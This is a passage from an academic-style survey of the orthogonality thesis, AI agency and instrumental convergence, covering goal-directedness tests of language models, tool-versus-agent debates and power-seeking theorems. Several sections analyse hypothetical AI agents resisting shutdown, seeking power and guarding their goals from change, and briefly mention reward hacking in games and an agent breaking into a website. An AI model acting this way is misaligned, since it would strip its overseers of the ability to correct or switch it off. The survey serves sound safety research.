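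Häggström also considers a view between the extremes, in which intelligent systems drift towards one of several stable goals. Developers would then have less freedom to choose a system's goals, and would need to start it close to a stable goal that people could accept.

### A paperclip calculator

A program could, without valuing paperclips, forecast better than any person how many of them a plan would produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* (2025) argues that if an alien offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them.

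A calculator that predicts how many paperclips a plan would produce is equally useful to somebody who wants to make paperclips and somebody who wants to prevent them. A developer could turn it into an agent with a short program that lists plans, gets a forecast for each, and carries out the one with the highest number. If the program chose the plan with the lowest number instead, the agent would have the same knowledge but the opposite goal. This fits what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve that goal.

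A real agent can't list every plan, so it has to learn which ones are worth considering, and much of what it learns will be specific to its goal. *orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by Beren Millidge that the ability to serve any goal equally well takes too much computation to be the normal case, so practical systems would fall somewhere between that and specialised skill. The calculator is therefore good evidence that intelligence and goals can be separate, but poor evidence that they will be separate in systems with limited computing power.

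Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, goes further and calls a world-dominating paperclip maker a contradiction. To control the world, a system would need an accurate model of it, including its own dependence on its surroundings. Morari thinks the system would then protect what it depends on, and counts this as ethical reasoning. But a farmer depends on cattle and still sends them to slaughter. A system that relied on human engineers would have a reason to keep them alive only until machines could do their work. Morari replies that no system could ever replace its whole environment, since processes such as weather are too complex to predict or fully control. That may be true, but depending on the weather need not give a system a reason to protect people.

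### A language model trained on human writing

A language model's goals and knowledge come largely from the same data. A medical text, for example, contains facts about drugs and signs that its author wanted patients to recover. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models, because they learn human values along with human knowledge, and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. Dung discusses a related suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton. If learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other facts depend on each other, developers could not easily remove one ability without damaging the other.

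Some evidence suggests that language models' values become more alike as the models become more capable. *Utility Engineering* (2025) represented each model's preferences as a set of numbers and found that these grew more similar as models increased in scale. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports a later comparison in which models that had to choose between options ranked them nearly identically. This similarity would be unlikely if training combined intelligence and goals at random.

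*Utility Engineering* suggests that the models' values are similar because their training data overlaps. If so, the data rather than the models' capability restricts their values, and an equally capable model trained on very different writing might have different ones. Similar values also aren't necessarily good. And a model's answers about which outcomes it prefers may not match what it would try to bring about as an agent.

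Human writing also contains a great variety of goals. A model trained on thousands of novels and court reports can imitate a nurse or a swindler, depending on the prompt. Learning knowledge and values together therefore doesn't guarantee that a capable model will act on good goals, although it makes some goals much more likely than others, and sand-counting is presumably not one of the likely ones.

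Later training can change the balance again. Dung notes that in standard reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward separately from the method that learns to obtain it. Some programs have become extremely good at collecting points in a video game by going round in circles, which their developers did not want. Dung says it is an open question whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with almost any reward. Some rewards may be too simple, or given too rarely, to teach a system much about the world.

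### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis does not specify how likely any goal is. If only ten of a million possible goals were safe, a developer who picked one at random would have a ten-in-a-million chance of picking a safe one. But developers choose data and rewards with particular results in mind, so estimating the real chance requires evidence about how training works and how often it goes wrong.

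The thesis also doesn't imply that an intelligent system has any goal. The paperclip calculator has none until somebody adds the program that chooses between plans. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, although nobody could observe its intelligence. Eric Drexler, in *The Resource Frame* (2026), accepts the thesis but denies that highly capable systems need goals of their own. If he is right, instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different final goals would all seek resources and survival, doesn't apply to every capable system.

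## What agency is and whether capable systems must have it

Turning the paperclip calculator into an agent takes little code and almost no extra computing power. If every highly capable system needed a separate step like this to become an agent, people could build capable systems that aren't agents. But training might tend to produce agents without that step, or agents might be so useful that companies always take it. In either case, agency would grow along with computing power.

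### Predicting a system by its goals

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. An engineer taking the "physical stance" would trace the electricity through the circuits. A programmer taking the "design stance" would follow the program's instructions and assume that the machine works. An opponent taking the "intentional stance" would assume that the computer has certain information and wants to win, then work out the most reasonable move. The best chess programs were already too complicated for their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent's best hope was to treat them as rational players.

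Dennett calls something an intentional system if people can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. It doesn't need to really have them. Whether to treat something this way is a practical choice, and the same person can treat a computer as a rational opponent during a game and as a set of circuits when it breaks.

By this standard, even very simple devices can qualify. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives an intentional explanation of a thermostat's behavior, in which the thermostat perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing a switch would warm it. Bennett contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to various sights and smells. We can explain what all these actions have in common only by citing the goal of getting food. A thermostat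 closes one switch for one physical reason, so talk of its desires adds nothing to the mechanical explanation.

The intentional stance is less helpful for predicting what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions. In the coin experiment, two different goals predicted the agent's behaviour equally well until researchers moved the coin, which changed the consequences of its actions.

### Changing the effects of an action

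In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their definition on experiments of that kind. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

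go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

go left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, the two results swap, and the mouse should head left even though the cheese is probably on the right. A mouse that learns about the ice over repeated trials and changes direction is choosing its actions for their effects.

Experimenters can also separate what an agent ultimately wants from what it uses as a means. If they give the mouse the same amount of cheese wherever it goes, it will stop responding to changes in the ice if cheese is all it wants. If it still responds, it must care about its position for some other reason.

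Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat wouldn't adapt and would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished program usually won't adapt once its weights are fixed.

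This distinction is less clear for language models, because they can respond to new information in a prompt without any change to their weights. A model told that a command now deletes files instead of copying them will probably stop using it to make copies. A version of the test that takes into account what the model reads would count this as adaptation.

The definition can also reveal influence that developers meant to avoid. A recommendation system rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. Other researchers had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, to remove its incentive to change the user. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build this model from records of how people reacted to past recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would change, and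 so would the recommendations, so the system could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

### Agency as several dimensions

Other researchers avoid a yes-or-no definition. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without being told how
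- directness of impact, or how far it affects the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time

Someone who uses a search engine to write a literature review must choose the search terms, read the papers and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic. A factory robot, by contrast, can work for months without an operator, but it follows a fixed procedure and affects only the product in front of it. Chan and colleagues therefore call such robots autonomous without calling them agents.

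Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much control a system has over its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. Complete control of a simulation therefore scores 3, the same as slight control of physical objects. They rated four systems:

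| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo could beat the best human players but has the lowest score on three of the four scales. The car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but can do fewer kinds of work. The scores are judgements rather than measurements. Two of the scales also cover things that are better kept separate from agency when studying how they relate to it. Generality is largely a matter of capability, and efficacy depends heavily on means of acting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings.

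### A thermostat, a chess engine, a chatbot and a coding agent

These accounts give different results for four familiar systems:

| System | Does it help to predict it by its goals? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Independence and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A little | No, though its designers would | Acts directly, but on one device |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, if it can search using the new rules | Plans ahead, but only within a game |
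| Chatbot | Often | Sometimes, if a user describes the change | Acts mainly through its readers |
| Coding agent | Yes | Often, by reading error messages | Takes many steps and changes files directly |

The chess engine is the best evidence here that great skill doesn't require much agency in the everyday sense. It pursues a goal very effectively during a game, but it doesn't look for opponents or try to stop people from closing the program. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards its moves has no reason to extend that stance beyond the game.

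The chatbot and the coding agent may be the same model, but the coding agent's scaffold lets it try another command when one fails. Agency in this case belongs to the model and scaffold together, so tests of the model alone could miss much of it. An agent can also do harm with no person in between. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) gives the example of an agent breaking into a website.

### Measuring effort apart from skill

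A model that fails a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by testing the parts of a task one at a time. They used the results to predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it used all its skill, then compared this with what it did:

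GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used its capabilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A model with weak capabilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

The tests took place in a text simulation with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, the standard deviation is 1 cm for one reading and 0.5 cm for the average of four.

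Suppose two blocks picked at random from a set of four make a tower 15 cm tall on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. A model measures blocks well enough that its towers should average 16.8 cm, but they average only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

In a second task, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. A third also required it to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and each part, for every number of blocks. They used 10,000 simulations to estimate how well the models would do if they fully used their skills.

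Most of the models did not fully use their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then started building without measuring again.

Skill and goal-directedness were only loosely related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than other models when they also had to decide what to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness across the four tasks, and this order largely matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well short of what its skills would allow.

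Long conversations can make models perform worse, but length was not the main cause of these results. When the team led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

The method assumes that a model tries hard on the short tests and understands how the parts fit together. It also measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short, for example, could stop measuring early because of that other goal. The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the team excluded reasoning models because they often invented the simulation's replies. The results are good evidence that a model can be capable without being equally goal-directed, but they provide little evidence about whether newer models have more of both.

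A high score isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical rules forbid some ways of pursuing a goal, such as using fraud to make money. An agent that used every skill it had towards its goal would follow such rules only if they were part of the goal.

### Looking for goals inside a model

A model can also fail because it has a false picture of its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a text map of a maze and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The team made 300 mazes, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to densely walled, and ran the model ten times in each.

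The share of moves on a shortest path fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest. It was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the maze's layout rather than following a habit such as always going right.

A key could still distract the model. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its prompt.

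To find out what information the model held about the maze, the team trained small programs called "probes" to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity, the numbers its network calculates on the way to an answer. The best type of probe identified around 70% of squares correctly. Its predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by fewer than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but it was much worse at identifying walls.

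The team then checked the model's moves against these reconstructed maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Many apparent lapses in goal-directedness may therefore be sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. Some of the matches must be coincidence, though, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct.

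Other probes could partly detect the model's plans. A probe predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% by guessing. Before the reasoning, a probe correctly predicted all of the next five moves in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to detect but the longer plan harder to detect.

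Information that a probe can read may play no part in the model's decisions. When the researchers altered the activity at a single layer, in the places where their probes had worked, the model's moves did not change. Altering every layer at once had an effect, but only at certain points in the text. The study provides good evidence that the model represents its position and goal, but weaker evidence of how it uses them.

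Summerfield and colleagues warn against attributing goals too readily, citing attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that the chimpanzee Nim would learn to talk, but recordings of their sessions showed him that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Arghal's team had better safeguards, including rotated mazes and a matched maze without the key. Claims about goals in larger systems need similar controls, but these are much harder to build when the setting is a company rather than a maze, because they would require two companies that are identical except for one feature.

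### The case for capability without agency

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that an advanced AI could work as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than most people but only displays the result, leaving the user to decide whether to drive. Karnofsky thought a much more intelligent system could calculate which action would best serve some purpose, then present its answer and reasoning without acting on them.

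Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the safety of this arrangement depends on whether people can judge the advice. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but people might not notice a flaw in a plan for a new kind of factory. A system that searches billions of plans for the highest-scoring one could find a plan that scores well because people will misunderstand it. Having a person decide whether to carry out the tool's plans prevents many accidents, but it gives less protection as the plans become harder to understand.

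Eric Drexler argues more broadly in *The Resource Frame* that people expect intelligent machines to have their own goals because of their experience with animals. Evolution kept organisms that survived and reproduced, so all their abilities developed to serve survival. AI developers keep the settings, designs and training methods that perform well on tasks, and they do not normally train a system for its own survival.

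Drexler compares AI development with breeding domestic animals. People chose cattle for milk and docility, and many of the resulting traits would be a disadvantage in the wild. He calls the usual outcome in AI "responsive agency", in which the system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or role and doesn't otherwise start projects. Developers can copy it, update it from outside and switch it on when they need it, so it has no need to preserve itself.

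For large projects, he would have some AI systems draft competing plans, others criticise them, and people choose among the plans. Other systems would carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, and separate ones would check the results. Each part could be extremely intelligent without any one system being in charge.

Drexler accepts that AI systems can learn goal-directed behaviour from human writing, and that reinforcement learning in an environment can produce it. But he claims that such agency depends on particular choices, so developers can make different ones. He doesn't claim that selecting AI for usefulness makes it safe. Social media companies, for example, selected algorithms for keeping people's attention, and the algorithms caused harm by doing this well.

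Critics can object to the comparison with cattle because usefulness and independence can overlap. Farmers don't want a cow that overcomes obstacles, but a company may well want an agent that does. If the company keeps the agents that finish long jobs despite errors and interruptions, this selection will favour persistence within the job, though it won't necessarily produce a wish to survive afterwards.

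*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a design called "Scientist AI" that would go further than responsive agency. One part would produce possible explanations of the data and assign a probability to each. Another would answer questions by combining them. For the probability that a proposed action causes harm, the calculation would be:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data), summed over the theories

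Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while a rival has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 30% chance. The combined chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would estimate 0.1%, about one-thirtieth of the combined chance.

The Scientist AI would have no preference about what happens after it answers. It could help researchers understand the world, or check another AI's actions and block any it estimated to be too risky. But the paper described a research plan, not a finished system, and the design would not stop an owner from adding a program that repeatedly queries the AI for the best action and then takes it.

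### Why agents may win

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI agents would outcompete AI tools for two reasons. People would prefer systems that do a job to systems that explain how to do it, and agents would become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from and how to use their computing power.

The first reason is partly about speed. If a coding agent takes 500 actions in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals add more than four hours. The person also has to understand every action, which is the work the customer wanted to avoid. In fields like high-speed trading, a system that waits for approval is almost useless.

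An example from programming illustrates the second. Suppose one of a program's last 1,000 versions introduced a fault that every later version shares. An agent can find the faulty change in about ten tests by testing the middle version, discarding half of the candidates and repeating. A system given only results from randomly selected versions can identify the change with certainty only if those results include both the last good version and the first bad one. For a 90% chance of that, it needs results from about 95% of the versions.

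A defender of tool AI can answer that choosing the next test takes very little agency. The system could recommend each test to a person, or run tests within fixed limits, without having any purpose beyond the search. Gwern's example therefore supports letting AI choose actions more than it supports giving AI lasting goals of its own. But letting AI choose has the same advantage for experiments, tools and subtasks, and each added choice makes the system more of an agent by the standards of Chan and colleagues.

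Training has moved in the direction Gwern expected. In 2025, OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks to train its research agent, Deep Research, and on real programming tasks to train the model behind its Codex agent. In such training, the model takes many actions before it gets a score, and it tends to score higher when it breaks a job into parts, recovers from mistakes and continues until the job is done. Developers who train a model this way build the habits of an agent into its weights, instead of adding agency to a finished predictor with a few lines of code.

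Chan and colleagues pointed in 2023 to strong economic and military incentives to build more agentic systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that by early 2025, Salesforce was aiming for a billion agents by the end of that year, and Anthropic had enabled Claude to move a cursor and click. Salesforce's sales target is weak evidence of use. METR's examination of agents at work inside four leading AI companies in early 2026 is better evidence, because these companies know the technology's faults and were using it anyway.

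### What is possible and what competition makes likely

Drexler argues that people who say capable AI must become a dangerous independent agent bear the heavier burden of proof, because their claim covers every possible design and a single capable design that stays under control would refute it. He is right about that claim, but someone who only expects companies to build such agents can accept that safer designs exist. That forecast depends on what the designs cost, how well they work and whether developers choose them.

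The spread of agents in 2025 and 2026 supports Gwern's prediction about what people would want. It also shows that developers can make agents work on long tasks, which was less certain in 2012 or 2016. Having a human approve each step is more burdensome on longer tasks, so the pressure to remove that approval probably grew as the time horizons METR measured rose.

It is weaker evidence that great capability requires agency. Companies spent heavily on training agents and, as far as outsiders can tell, much less on systems like Scientist AI, so nobody knows how the two would compare with equal investment. The same models also continued to work as chatbots. Some of the progress that made agents useful came from pretraining, which by itself produces a predictor.

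The spread of agents does not refute Drexler's account of responsive agency either. Most commercial agents start when a user gives them a job and stop when it is finished. OpenAI chose the question and assigned the computing power for the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The project resembled Drexler's proposed division of labour, with separate groups pursuing different approaches. But OpenAI used its Codex agent to decide which ideas to pass between the groups, a task that a more cautious plan might have left to people. An organisation can keep the structure Drexler recommends and still hand its decisions to AI one at a time, as the people making them become the slowest part of the process.

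Non-agentic systems may be more likely to be adopted as guards for AI agents than as replacements for them. A company that would lose customers by giving up agents could still use a non-agentic system, such as a Scientist AI, to check their riskiest actions. The only drawbacks would be extra computation, delay and false alarms. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of them, people have to review 100 a day. If the guard wrongly blocks only 0.01%, they have to review one a day, and the company has much less reason to switch the guard off.

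## Whether more capable goal-seekers seek power

An agent with a long job to finish has a reason to keep running and to get whatever the job needs. The more capable it is, the more ways it can find to do both. Some researchers think this holds for almost any goal, so a capable enough agent might try to gain power over people even if its goal has nothing to do with them.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He expected advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect themselves from harm and their goals from change, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom later gave a similar list, which also included seeking better technology, and named the idea instrumental convergence. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests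 an urge. People usually feel no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals.

### The steps of the argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The system has final goals, and later events affect how well it achieves them.
2. For most such goals, it helps to stay in operation and have more resources.
3. The system is capable enough to recognise this.
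4. It acts accordingly.

The first step requires goals, and Drexler denies that every highly capable system has them. The second step is a claim about the world. The third step depends on capability, since Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to notice what would help it. The fourth step requires agency, because the system must choose its own actions. It also depends on capability and means of acting, because an agent has little reason to attempt a plan that will probably fail.

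Even a modest goal can pass the second step. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will continue if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Any real downside would eventually stop it. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The paperclip example shows why this matters, since it is unclear whether a rise from 99.99% to 99.999% certainty gives an agent much reason to do anything.

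### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, the world is a set of states, actions lead from one state to another, and a goal assigns a number to each state. The agent always takes the best actions for its goal. They measure its power in a given state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Unlike power in the everyday sense, this doesn't require the agent to overcome anyone's resistance.

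Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose between three others, A, B and C. Its goal gives each of the four outcomes a value, drawn at random from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so "off" is best for a quarter of goals and staying on is best for three quarters. With n outcomes open to an agent that stays on, the share is:

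share of goals that favour staying on = n / (n + 1)

That is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for 99.

The same ratio appears without any random draw. Four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 10 in six of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, so three arrangements favour staying on for every one that favours being off.

Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved the stronger n-to-1 ratio and extended the result to agents that choose imperfectly, provided that changing an agent's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another.

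The shutdown theorem applies to agents that care about their average results over the indefinite future. An agent that cares only about the next moment has no reason to keep later options open. If being off and being on are each a single next state, a random goal is equally likely to favour either. This part of the argument therefore depends on long-term planning, one of the characteristics of agency that Chan and colleagues list.

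The theorem also counts goals without measuring how much they favour staying on. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" is worth 0.5 on average and the best of A, B and C is worth 0.75. If resisting the switch-off costs the agent an amount c, the share of goals that still favour resisting is:

share = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

A penalty of 0.25 for resisting reduces the share of goals for which resistance is worthwhile from 75% to about 50%. With 99 open outcomes and the same penalty, the share is about 74%. Adding more outcomes would raise it further, but never above 75%.

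### How capability adds outcomes

The number n should include only outcomes the agent knows how to bring about. Turner and colleagues compare this with a lottery, where a person could pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win.

Their example has five possible end states. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings can only act at random. After some practice, it can reliably reach three of the end states. Reaching either of the other two requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An agent that finds both actions can choose among all five. If the alternative were being switched off, being able to reach five end states instead of three would raise the share of goals that favour staying on from 75% to 83%.

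More knowledge can also change which actions increase the agent's power. In the example, one path leads to two end states that are easy to reach, while the other leads to one that is easy to reach and two that are hard. The less capable agent has more choice on the first path, and the more capable agent has more choice on the second.

Turner and Tadepalli apply similar reasoning to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. DQN, an early learning program, explored so poorly that no choice of rewards for the items could have made it leave the first room. A program able to explore three more rooms could take either the key in the first room or a sword elsewhere. If its rewards favoured the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would send it after the sword. Go-Explore, which explores much better, could choose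 between many more combinations of items.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to make agents easier to redirect in this way, so that more of the goals developers might choose would lead to power-seeking. Their evidence comes from one game and some simpler examples, so extending it to companies and governments remains speculative. The effect they expect is plausible, though, because an agent that can't copy its files to another computer gains nothing from wanting to, whatever its goal is.

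### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

The figure of three goals in four is a reasonable guess only if you know nothing about the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, although it may be hard to specify one that never favours harmful power-seeking.

Knowing what developers are training for can raise or lower the estimate. A robot that is switched off can't fetch coffee, so the goal of fetching coffee favours staying on more reliably than a random goal does. But a developer could reward an agent for stopping on request, which would make being off the most valuable outcome whenever somebody asks for it. The result then depends on whether the agent learns that goal or one that only resembled it during training.

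In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks a default tendency to seek power matters because developers may struggle to be confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed it. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. But Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have random goals, and considers it unclear how hard it will be to give them good ones.

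### How strong the tendency is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and still finds only weak tendencies. Gallow first argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take most of their time and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to acquire resources.

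For a single choice between two actions, Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either one, however many consequences each might have. The example with A, B and C is different because the agent gets to choose again after it stays on. If chance decided between A, B and C instead, staying on would be the better choice for only half of goals. The advantage of staying on comes from these later choices, so only agents that can steer events have it.

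Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is somewhat biased towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. The bias towards leaving less to chance can be slight. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, their chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias can also discourage some items on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement. An agent may be unable to foresee what it would do after improving its own intelligence, so doing so could leave more to chance.

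Gallow therefore concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's later claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. This is a fair judgement about all possible decisions, but it is less reassuring about particular ones. The third tendency can be strong when one option ends all the agent's choices and the other leaves many open, as in a decision about whether to allow itself to be switched off for good. Gallow knows of no natural way to estimate which decisions a superintelligence would face, and neither the theorem nor its critics can provide that information.

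Tarsney finds that power can't always predict a choice even when an agent has plenty of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and chance will select one. An agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. Their results for two kinds of agent are:

| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
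|---|---|---|
| Avoid one terrible outcome, with the other nine equally good | 100% success | 92% success |
| Get one excellent outcome, with the other nine equally bad | 11% success | 25% success |

The first agent wants protection and the second wants influence. You can't predict which option an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goal, so there is no single measure of power that agents with random goals always tend to increase.

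Tarsney argues that the exception is a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome can both rule out a terrible one and guarantee an excellent one, so such power is attractive for nearly any goal. Capability matters a great deal because only an extremely capable agent would have a realistic chance of getting this power. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other opportunities.

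### How much power, and at whose expense

An agent could stay switched on by asking its owner for another hour or by locking the owner out of the building, and both count equally in the worked example. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues therefore doesn't show that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which arguments about catastrophe need to show.

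Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

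The theorem also doesn't cover when seeking power would mean taking it from other agents, which Turner and colleagues did not yet understand formally. Seeking power doesn't always take it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses any. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and none will give way.

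A defender of the argument can reply that an AI system might lack the concerns that stop Thorstad from robbing banks. Thorstad accepts that training will often produce slightly wrong goals, but thinks more evidence is needed to show that they will be catastrophically wrong. For example, a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise concerns that a badly worded instruction leaves out, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent, which researchers test separately.

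### Whether an agent would protect its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a separate objection about goal preservation in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its present goals. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips switches to the goal of making stamps. Before the switch, it has not yet failed to pursue paperclips. Afterwards, making paperclips is no longer its goal. So it never irrationally neglects the means to a goal it has at the time.

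The natural reply is that switching goals is itself an action, and the agent decides whether to take it while it still wants paperclips, so it will normally refuse, like Häggström's paperclip maker. The objection shows that the definition of rationality doesn't settle whether an agent will switch. But if developers know that a system judges every action by its present goal, they can still expect it to resist changes to that goal. There is less reason to expect this of other designs.

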